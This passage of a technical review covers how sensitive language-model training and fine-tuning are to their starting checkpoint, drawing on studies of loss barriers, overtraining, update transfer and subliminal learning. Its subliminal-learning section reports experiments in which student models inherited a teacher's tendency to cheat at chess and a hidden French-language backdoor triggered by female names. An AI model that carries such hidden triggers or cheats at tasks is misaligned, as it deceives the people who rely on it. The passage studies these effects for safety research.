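| Relative difference between weights after 1,000 steps | 0.39–0.40 | Below 0.015 |
| Most likely next tokens that differed after 1,000 steps | About 27% | 1–1.5% |
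| Generated texts that stayed identical after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |

At step 2,000, changing the weights by 10⁻⁵ of their overall length altered 35.7% of the most likely next tokens within 200 steps. It also changed 16.2% of the multiple-choice answers. On a sample of 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

Across the three random seeds, the difference between updates was 25, 46 and 11 times as large from the high-scoring checkpoint as from the low-scoring one. The sensitive checkpoint came at a different step in each run, between 1,500 and 3,500.

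The learning rate may explain much of this. In Liu and colleagues' schedule, it was almost four times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the final difference between updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate and 0.64 with the sensitivity score. The researchers also compared ten pairs of checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with almost equal learning rates and similar losses. In the median pair, the updates from the checkpoint with the higher sensitivity score differed by only 0.003 more. A run with a 20% lower learning rate still had sensitive and stable checkpoints, but its learning rate also fell during training, so it does not rule out the learning rate as the explanation.

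Adding the score to simpler measures reduced the prediction error on a new seed by 6% for changed tokens but raised it by 4% for early growth. With only three seeds, neither result is reliable. The experiments clearly show that sensitivity varies during pre-training, but they don't show that this score predicts it better than the learning rate does.

The size of the initial change made little difference. Weight changes of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ led to similar separations after 200 steps, whereas under a Jacobian approximation, the largest would have 100 times the effect of the smallest. Liu and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the runs had already moved far beyond the range in which the effect is proportional to the change. A Jacobian for the whole continuation would then be a poor guide, even for changes of one part in a million.

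### A weaker effect in OLMo-1B

The same experiment on OLMo-1B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, produced much smaller differences. The researchers continued training the finished base model for 2,000 steps and tested small changes at several points. On average, 2.27% of the most likely next tokens differed after 200 steps and 2.30% after 1,000. About two-thirds of the generated texts stayed identical.

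Fine-tuning resembles this experiment more than the small model's pre-training, because it also continues from a trained model, usually at a low learning rate. The peak learning rate for OLMo-1B was 40 times lower than for the small model. The models also differed in size, training data and other settings, so the comparison cannot show which difference made OLMo-1B more stable.

The researchers also trained OLMo-1B with a combination of AdamW and Muon. Changing the training data from step 1,000 altered 8.7% of the most likely next tokens after 200 steps, while small changes to the weights or optimizer state altered at most 1.9%. A developer who resumes training with a different data order may therefore see larger differences than one who starts from slightly different weights.

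### The price of stability

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the small model's training less sensitive. In the periods with the highest scores, they lowered the learning rate, weakened Adam's running average of gradients, made its scaling adapt more slowly and limited the size of updates. With these adjustments, a weight change of 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 altered the most likely next token in 0.83% of cases, down from 35.7%, and 88.3% of generated texts stayed identical, up from 0.8%.

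The changes to the optimizer raised the validation loss from 3.92 to 4.03. This increase of 0.11 nats (natural-logarithm units) means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability, as a geometric average. A stronger version reduced the differences between updates further but raised the loss to 4.14. The optimizer changes also made each training step take 21% longer.

Choosing the periods by sensitivity score rather than gradient size added little. When the researchers applied the same measures at the checkpoints with the largest gradients, 0.76% of next tokens differed and the validation loss was almost the same, although the share of generated texts that stayed identical was about 8 percentage points lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from restraining the optimizer rather than from how the periods are chosen. In safety fine-tuning, the same restraint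 could also make the model learn refusals more slowly.

### Applying the probe to safety fine-tuning

No published study appears to have used these methods to measure how safety fine-tuning depends on its starting checkpoint, although the tools exist. Every fine-tuning run in the experiment would need the same examples, order and random draws, an empty optimizer state and deterministic software. A suitable score would be the log-probability of refusing a set of held-out harmful requests minus the log-probability of complying. A similar score for harmless requests would show whether the model had learned to refuse everything.

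One REPLAY pass would give r, the gradient of the refusal score with respect to the starting weights. Forward passes could then follow particular changes to those weights through the whole run, instead of through three steps at a frozen checkpoint. Random changes would measure typical sensitivity. A small fraction of the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints would be more relevant to a developer deciding whether to switch between them. The two calculations can also be checked against each other, because s · (J × d) must equal r · d. If they disagree, the software has an error or the arithmetic has lost too much precision.

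The researchers would also have to train from checkpoints changed by several small amounts. If doubling the change doubles its effect on the refusal score, the gradient predicts the effect well at that scale, and three such runs are enough to calculate the metasmoothness. Existing evidence does not show whether metagradients would be reliable for ordinary safety fine-tuning. They made accurate predictions for fine-tuning with a modified version of Adam, but the small model's pre-training was too non-linear for them to be useful. The researchers can also record actual refusals in the same runs.

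The problems in Liu and colleagues' study suggest several controls. Fine-tuning an unchanged copy of a checkpoint should produce an identical model, and any change should be measured after the software has rounded the weights. The learning rate should be the same for every checkpoint. A sensitivity score would also have to predict changes in refusals better than simple measures, such as the size of the updates, when tested on seeds not used to design it.

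With one reverse pass and six additional training runs, the experiment would take roughly ten times as much compute as the original fine-tuning, plus any forward passes. If r · d predicts the effect of moving the starting weights 1% of the way from one checkpoint to another, but not the effect of moving them all the way, the developer will still have to fine-tune from the second checkpoint and test the result.

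## Training two nearly identical checkpoints and comparing the results

The most direct way to find out how much a small difference between checkpoints matters is to train from both and compare the finished models. Kwok and colleagues did this for networks ranging from a small image classifier to OLMo-1B. They copied a network, slightly changed the copy's weights and trained both versions under identical conditions. To see how stability changes, they made the copies at various points in training runs that began from either random or pre-trained weights.

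When the researchers left the copy unchanged, the final networks were identical, so any difference must come from the change to the weights. They express the size of this change as a percentage of the size of the network's weights at random initialization.

### Distances, barriers and internal representations

The simplest of their four measures is the distance between the two sets of final weights. The second is the loss barrier. For final weights u and v and a loss L, it is

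barrier = largest value of L(αu + (1 − α)v) − [αL(u) + (1 − α)L(v)]

as α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss at a point on the straight line between the networks. The bracket is the loss at the same point if it changed evenly from one end to the other. In the double well from the earlier section, runs that end at −1 and +1 both have zero loss, but the loss halfway between them is 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25. If the loss is bowl-shaped all along the line, the barrier is zero, however far apart the networks are. Researchers use the term linear mode connectivity for pairs of networks with almost no barrier between them.

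Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can also have a barrier between them. For example, suppose two networks compute f(x) = a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x, one with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0, and the other with these values swapped. Both return x, but halfway between them all four weights are 0.5 and the output is 0.5x. Kwok and colleagues therefore use an algorithm to reorder one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, and then compute the barrier again.

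Their fourth measure compares internal representations, the numbers that the network's last block produces for a fixed set of inputs. It is the angle between the two networks' representations, which is 0 degrees when they represent the inputs in the same way and 90 degrees when the representations are unrelated.

Kwok and colleagues report barriers in the loss on the training data, so a low barrier is only limited evidence about safety. In the two-weight model, the barrier between (2, 1) and (2.1, 0.9) is zero because every point between them fits the training example, but the two models give different answers on the input (1, −1), which they were not trained on.

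### Starting from random weights

The first experiments used ResNet-20, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Changing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training led to large barriers between the final networks. Changing a single weight was enough, even though the change was well below normal hardware noise.

The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, or about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. After the halfway point, only changes of around 10% produced any barrier. The learning rate was still rising during the first 2% of training, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the early drop in sensitivity.

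Reordering the units did not lower the barriers. A better matching algorithm might have lowered them, but this kind of matching does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights. Pairs of networks with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal representations. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions rather than reordered versions of the same one.

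*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that linearly connected networks tend to agree on the top singular vectors of their weight matrices, which matter most for performance. Larger random changes during training raised the loss barrier between networks and removed this agreement at the same time. Averaging two connected networks may therefore keep the components they share and cancel only minor ones, though the paper presents this as speculation.

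A longer warm-up (the period when the learning rate rises) and a wider, shallower network lowered the barriers, while Adam raised them. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up still left some instability at the start. Kwok and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the effects of batch size and weight decay in their main text and appendix.

### Starting from pre-trained weights

Fine-tuning was generally much more stable. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (which has 100 categories) and fine-tuned it on the other. The table shows the results of changing the fully pre-trained weights at the first of 20,000 fine-tuning steps.

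| Change to the weights | Final distance, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Barrier | Final distance, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 | 68.1 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 | 70.7 | 0.01 |

The networks ended in the same low-loss region but with different weights. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved after only 0.24% of pre-training was much less stable and behaved more like training from scratch.

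More pre-training did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint was the least stable, with the highest barriers. One of these was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy on QNLI after fine-tuning rose from 84% to 89% to 91% across the three checkpoints, so a developer who chose a more stable one would have got a less accurate model.

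The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of training on school mathematics problems, and later checkpoints again led to higher barriers. They then compared two vision transformers of the same size. The one with an extra stage of training on a second image dataset had barriers about ten times higher. However, the length of training may not be the cause, because the extra stage used different data and an unknown learning-rate schedule.

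Kwok and colleagues call the contrast between ResNets and these models the "pre-training paradox". They suspect that the later checkpoints had overfitted their pre-training data, but they did not test this.

### Where the linear picture fails

If the training Jacobian described these runs well, making the starting change 1,000 times larger would make the final distance 1,000 times larger. In the ResNet-50 results, doing so increased the distance by only 3% to 4%. Even a starting change of 0.001% was too large for the final distance to be proportional to it. Liu and colleagues saw the same saturation in their small language model.

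The growth over time does not fit linear theory either. The theory would allow exponential growth, but neither the distance between ResNet-20 runs nor the barrier grew exponentially, and starting changes of different sizes produced almost indistinguishable curves. Multiplying one curvature-based growth factor over a whole run would therefore give a poor forecast.

Distance also does not reliably predict the barrier. In the ResNet experiments, networks that ended further apart had higher barriers, and the barrier rose roughly exponentially with distance. This relationship was weak or absent for MultiBERT and vision transformers. It was clearer for OLMo-1B, so language models differ in how closely the barrier tracks distance. A smaller distance does not always mean more similar predictions, either. When Liu and colleagues trained OLMo-1B with a combination of AdamW and Muon, the relative distance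 between paired models fell from 0.00022 to 0.00004 while the difference between their predicted probabilities grew.

So even if developers correctly predict how far apart two fine-tuned models will end up, they still won't know how differently the models behave. The gradient of a particular score, such as the refusal gradient in the previous section, avoids this problem because it accounts for direction. But its prediction is also linear, so saturation limits it too.

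### Path dependence

Researchers who worry that training could turn out differently often use the term path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training, including the random seed, the data order, small differences between two laboratories' procedures and anything done early in training to steer the result.

A training process can be path-dependent without being sensitive to small changes in its starting point. In the double well, a run from +0.5 ends near +1 and a run from −0.5 ends near −1, yet training erases almost any small change to either start. The post describes language models that might behave this way, settling early in training into one of a few stable clusters. The effect of a weak intervention would then fade, while a strong one would move the model permanently into another cluster. Two runs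 may also end at distant weights and still behave alike.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show that how well a model generalises after fine-tuning can depend on chance differences in its pretraining. They pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. On test questions that did mix them, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

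Changing the fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect, except for models on the border between failing and succeeding. Pre-training loss did not predict which starting checkpoints would generalize well. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations. When they trained two poor models to copy a good model's representations, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27% and 28%. When they trained the poor models to imitate the good model's predictions instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. Here, ordinary training produced models with similar outputs that responded differently to the same fine-tuning. The task is artificial, but copying representations also improved weak versions of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

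These results concern accuracy, but the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues also showed path dependence in safety behaviour. For all 25 pre-training datasets they tested, models from the same pre-training run were more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models with different pre-training seeds were.

### Does longer pre-training make fine-tuning more uniform?

If fine-tuning from one checkpoint always produced similar models, a safety test of one would be evidence about the others. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 post, argues that similar models are more likely when pre-training is close to convergence, the point where further training hardly lowers the loss.

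Models fine-tuned from BERT with different random seeds often have barriers between them, whereas those fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pre-training, do not. Earlier research had also found that linearly connected BERT models generalize to unfamiliar data in similar ways. Based on these results, the post suggests that a heavily pre-trained model lies deep in one low-loss region, where one set of features is clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run uses it.

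Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only once, and training usually stops far from convergence. The post therefore predicts that fine-tuning them will be path-dependent, and that models trained on more data for their size, such as LLaMA, will give more consistent results than GPT-3. Its author wrote it in about two hours and calls the conclusions speculative.

Kwok and colleagues' ResNet results support the argument, but their MultiBERT and OLMo results count against it. The MultiBERT experiment compares checkpoints from a single pre-training run, whereas BERT and RoBERTa are different models. If the argument were right, the last MultiBERT checkpoint, taken after around 100 passes through the data, should have given the most uniform results, but it gave the least uniform results on two tasks.

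One kind of experiment changes the random seed, while the other changes the weights once. As the first section explained, different random draws should cause at least as much divergence as a single small change, so the MultiBERT results are relevant to the post's claim. However, they cover one older model and average only two runs per setting, and linear connectivity in the training loss is only indirect evidence of similar behaviour on safety tests.

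### Catastrophic overtraining

Longer pre-training can also make the fine-tuned model worse, which Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pre-training runs of three open models, and for each checkpoint they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

OLMo-1B kept improving as a base model up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. But after instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. It also did worse on standard benchmarks, and overall it was no better than a version with half as much pre-training. After fine-tuning to answer questions about images, versions with more pre-training did better at that task but lost more of their other abilities. A 7-billion-weight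 OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

These checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later ones had been trained on more data and had a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run.

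The first experiment added random Gaussian noise to the finished weights, with no training afterwards. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pre-training. At first, the base model improved faster than this damage grew, so the noisy model improved too. Beyond a certain number of pre-training tokens, the noisy model got worse. With more noise, this turning point came after fewer tokens.

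Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model also learned the new task less well. Even with the best learning rate for the new task, longer pre-training eventually worsened predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets.

Springer and colleagues' experiments measure how much fine-tuning damages a checkpoint's existing knowledge, while Kwok and colleagues' paired runs measure how far apart two nearby checkpoints end up. A checkpoint could lose a great deal of knowledge in fine-tuning even if every neighbouring checkpoint lost exactly the same.

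### Why a later feature can do harm

Springer and colleagues explain the turning point with a network made of two d × d matrices, W₁W₂, trained to reproduce a target matrix. The target's singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … represent features. When training starts from small weights, the network learns these features one at a time, strongest first.

Leaving feature n unlearned adds σ_n² to the loss. Learning it removes that cost but makes the weights larger, and larger weights in one matrix amplify noise in the other. If the noise has standard deviation γ, this adds an average of 2dγ²σ_n. In the idealized case, learning the feature therefore changes the noisy model's loss by

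σ_n × (2dγ² − σ_n)

With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.8, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01. Since the weakest features are learned last, more training eventually makes the noisy model worse.

For fine-tuning, they assume a second target with the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning cannot alter a feature that the model has not learned, but it moves a learned feature to its new strength. Suppose a feature has strength 0.1 in pre-training and 0.3 in fine-tuning. The extra pre-training loss is 0.1² = 0.01 for a model that never learned the feature, and (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 for a model that learned it and was then fully fine-tuned.

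According to the theorem, overtraining is inevitable without regularization, but only if the new task makes the later features much stronger than they were in pre-training. Penalizing movement away from the starting checkpoint can delay the damage, but the model then fits the new task less well.

### Token count or learning rate?

Later studies reproduced the effect but put more emphasis on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell only near the end. They estimated sharpness from how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. For SmolLM3, the loss of abilities after fine-tuning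 jumped at the same point. The timing suggests that the falling learning rate was the cause, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either lowering the learning rate or keeping it constant to the end. The constant-rate models had a higher pre-training loss, but after fine-tuning they scored on average 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best models with a falling rate on tests of instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. The advantage also appeared in a run of 2 trillion tokens.

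The final learning rate cannot fully explain the differences in fragility, because it was zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small-model runs and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. But a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments do not fully separate the effect of training length from the effect of low learning rates.

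Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested ways to prevent the problem. The team includes several of the researchers who first reported overtraining, so it is not an independent replication. For a fine-tuning update Δ, they approximate the increase in pre-training loss as

½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature along Δ)

Unlike curvature alone, this product does not depend on the units of the weights. In models with 60 million weights, curvature along the update rose with the number of pre-training tokens. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pre-training, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

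Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay both reduced the damage. So did sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point with higher loss and so favours flatter regions. In one comparison, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.1 for a model pre-trained with SAM and by 0.5 for one pre-trained with AdamW. Watts and colleagues also used SAM for the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training. Its benchmark scores fell 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics, although the base model was slightly worse. SAM did not reduce the losses after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

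All of these studies measure loss or benchmark scores, and none tests refusals. They also start from base models, whereas most refusal training comes later. A model trained from a sharper base checkpoint might lose its refusals more easily when it is fine-tuned again after refusal training, but the refusal training could first move it to a flatter region.

The damage also depends on how fine-tuning begins. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses Springer and colleagues' setting but shifts gradually from the pre-training loss to the instruction-tuning loss instead of switching all at once. With this method, the best result on one instruction dataset came from the final checkpoint, which had the most pre-training.

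## Carrying fine-tuning updates and traits from one checkpoint to another

When a developer releases a new base model, people who fine-tuned the old one have to decide whether to repeat the work. They can instead add the old model's fine-tuning update (its fine-tuned weights minus its starting weights, or diff vector) to the new model. This works only if the two checkpoints need roughly the same update, so trying it also tests how fine-tuning depends on its starting point.

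### When two checkpoints need the same update

Let u(start) be the update that training produces from a given checkpoint. The training map and its Jacobian are then

F(start) = start + u(start)

J = I + Du

where Du holds the derivatives of the update with respect to the starting weights. For a second checkpoint that differs from the first by a small amount d, the borrowed update differs from the one that real fine-tuning would produce by about

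Du × d = (J − I) × d

In the two-weight model from the earlier sections, training from (1, 0) gives the update (1, 1). Training from (1.1, −0.1) gives exactly the same update, because training leaves the difference between these two checkpoints unchanged. Training from (1.1, 0) gives (0.95, 0.95), so adding (1, 1) to that checkpoint overshoots, and the model outputs 3.1 on the training example instead of 3.

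Weight updates transfer poorly between checkpoints when training is insensitive to its start. If training erases the difference between two checkpoints, J is close to zero, and the two updates must differ by enough to cancel that difference. In the double well, a run from 0.5 needs an update of about +0.5 and a run from 0.9 needs about +0.1. Both end near 1, but the first run's update would take the second weight to 1.4. If an update transfers exactly, fine-tuning preserves the difference between the two checkpoints, including any hidden flaw that only one of them has.

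### Adding updates across Llama versions

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, 2025) tried this with Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, two versions of Meta's open model with 8 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the other base model, with no further training. The table gives percentage scores for school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

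| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 update | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 update | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

The transferred updates turned both base models into competent instruction followers. On competition mathematics, each combined model scored close to the Instruct model that supplied the update, so much of that skill seems to come from the update. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint. The two Instruct models differ so much in mathematics that Meta probably trained them differently, and if so, their updates would differ even if both had started from the same weights.

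Updates for single languages also transferred. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the update to Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%. The same procedure raised the score by 4.7 points in Malagasy but lowered it by 0.7 in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

### Where transfer fails

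In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each separately on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, and added each resulting update to every other checkpoint. Three checkpoints came from the first stage of pre-training and two from the second, which used more scientific and mathematical data. The table shows GSM8K scores.

| Checkpoint | Before fine-tuning | Best borrowed update | Worst borrowed update | Own fine-tuning |
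|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, step 300,000 | 13.2 | 19.0 | 11.8 | 45.1 |
| Stage 1, step 600,000 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| Stage 1, step 929,000 (end) | 24.4 | 39.8 | 22.6 | 60.4 |
| Stage 2, step 6,000 | 64.5 | 72.9 | 25.9 | 75.7 |
| Stage 2, step 12,000 (end) | 65.5 | 77.1 | 17.3 | 75.5 |

Transferring an update between the two stage 2 checkpoints worked about as well as fine-tuning directly. Transfer worked less well between checkpoints that were further apart. The first checkpoint gained 31.9 points from its own fine-tuning but at most 5.8 from a transferred update. The last two checkpoints lost more than half of their accuracy when given updates from the first two.

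Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between strong models that lie close together with no loss barrier between them. They infer this from which transfers succeeded and do not report barrier measurements. The effects of strength and closeness are also hard to separate, because the two strongest checkpoints are 6,000 steps apart, while the stage 1 checkpoints are at least 300,000 steps apart.

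Even when two checkpoints are close together in training, transferring fine-tuning updates between them can work in one direction and fail in the other. The update from the end of stage 1 raised the score of the first stage 2 checkpoint, only 6,000 steps later, from 64.5% to 68.6%. But the update from that stage 2 checkpoint lowered the score of the end-of-stage-1 checkpoint from 24.4% to 22.6%. The gap between the two updates is the same size in both directions, so the weights alone can't explain this. The later update may rely on mathematical skills that the model acquired in stage 2.

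On this one score, further fine-tuning removed nearly all of a large difference between starting checkpoints. The final checkpoint scored between 17.3% and 77.1%, depending on which of the four borrowed updates was added to it. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each combined model on the mathematics data, all four scored between 77.2% and 78.8%.

### Benchmark scores, weights and safety

None of these experiments measured safety behaviour. Lin and colleagues tested mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, so their results do not show whether transferring an update also transfers refusal behaviour or damages any the receiving model already had.

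The scores are also weak evidence about Du. Llama 3.0 Instruct and the Llama 3.0 base model with the 3.1 update both score 76.6% on IFEval, but their scores on competition mathematics are 16 points apart, so their weights must differ even though their IFEval scores do not. Many different final weights can produce the same score, so a borrowed update can succeed on a benchmark even if it is far from the one that real fine-tuning would have found.

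Researchers could measure the gap directly by fine-tuning two checkpoints in the same way, subtracting one update from the other and comparing the length of the difference with that of either update. Lin and colleagues have already done the training this would need for the OLMo checkpoints. Testing whether the combined models refuse requests would take little extra work.

### Realigning the neurons first

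Adding one model's fine-tuning update to another model makes sense only if weights in the same position do the same job in both. The previous section described two networks of the form a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x that both return x, one using only its first unit and the other only its second. Fine-tuning the first network to return 0.5x lowers a₁ and b₁ from 1 to about 0.71. If we add that update to the second network, its unused first unit gets two weights of −0.29, whose positive product raises the output to 1.09x. If we swap the two units in the update before adding it, the output is 0.5x, as intended.

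*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers. Its method pairs the attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) of the two base models by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which do not depend on the order of the units. It then matches the units within each pair of heads and reorders the update accordingly. The method needs no data or training.

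They tested it on two versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, with the same architecture but different pre-training data. Adding the updates without reordering units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on satellite images and by 22.0 points on photographs of house numbers. After reordering, the same updates raised accuracy by 5.0 and 3.6 points. The receiving models still scored only about 54% and 50%, while the fine-tuned models the updates came from scored above 95%. Separately pre-trained models evidently differ in much more than the order of their units. These tests covered image and text classification and, again, did not measure safety behaviour.

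### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on part of its fine-tuning through the data it generates. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a "teacher" model has some trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else. When they fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers, it starts to prefer owls too.

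Students can also pick up more serious traits than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers steered a teacher model into cheating at a chess game it could not win fairly. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another student picked up a backdoor and answered in French on 23.5% of prompts that contained a female name, and never on those with a male name. In both experiments the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. Teacher and student always came from the same base model, and the students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers.

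### The shared-initialization theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point should help. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates the core of the theorem in a few lines, using a Jacobian.

Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's fine-tuning has moved it by a small update τ. Let P be the table of derivatives of the model's outputs on the unrelated data with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on that data then differ from the student's by about P × τ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, it moves by

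Δ = η × Pᵀ × P × τ

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's update is

τ · Δ = η × |P × τ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's update, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that update changes the unrelated outputs. If τ came from a small gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards mentioning owls, a small enough student step also lowers that loss.

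The two-weight model shows the effect. The teacher's weights start at (1, 0) and move to (2, 1) after training on the input (1, 1), which raises its output on that input from 1 to 3. The student also starts at (1, 0) and is trained only to copy the teacher's output of 2 on the input (1, 0). Its weights move to (2, 0), which raises its output on (1, 1) from 1 to 2 even though it was never trained on that input. If the student is trained to copy the teacher on (1, −1) instead, its weights don't change, because the teacher's training did not change the output on that input.

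Now suppose the student starts at (3, −2), where its output on (1, 1) is also 1. Copying the teacher on (1, 0) moves it to (2, −2) and lowers its output on (1, 1) to 0, so from this starting point the same training moves the student away from the trait.

This derivation assumes identical starting weights, a small teacher update, and a single small step of plain gradient descent on the teacher's outputs. With Adam, the overlap can be negative. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* notes that the theorem covers only the first update and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar one-step result for networks that compute two sets of outputs from the same internal features, where the student copies one set and the trait appears in the other.

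The theorem also leaves open what happens when the starts differ, because it shows only that a shared start is sufficient for some transfer under its assumptions, not that it is necessary.

### Varying what teacher and student share

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared initialization is necessary for subliminal learning. They used small base models whose pre-training histories overlap to different degrees, mostly versions of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights. In their experiments, "initialization" means the random weights before pre-training, whereas in the theorem it means the weights from which teacher and student are fine-tuned. Only their "same model" condition meets the theorem's assumption.

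Each teacher was fine-tuned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal. It then generated number sequences, and students trained on 10,000 of these sequences. Each student was tested on 50 new prompts of this kind for the probability that it names the teacher's animal. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, before it acquired the preference. A run counts as a success only if the student's probability is higher than that of every control for the same animal and pair of models, across all training settings.

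| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initialization, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
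| OLMo: different initialization, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Even the 19% is far more than expected by chance. If the preference had no effect, the share for Pythia pairs with nothing in common would exceed about 2% only one time in twenty. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

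The medians overstate typical transfer because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. They also combine four animals, and for dogs alone the order in the table is reversed, with a median gain of 3.3 points when models shared only the data order and 5.6 when they shared neither the data order nor the initialization. Averaged over all the dog runs, these two conditions did not differ significantly, but sharing only the initialization gave 6.8 points more transfer than sharing neither. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at modelling ordinary text.

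For OLMo, a shared initialization made no detectable difference. The three conditions with different models did not differ significantly from one another, and all showed much less transfer than the same-model condition. The OLMo experiments used one animal and few models, so they could have missed a small benefit. But both families lost most of the transfer when teacher and student started from different pre-trained checkpoints.

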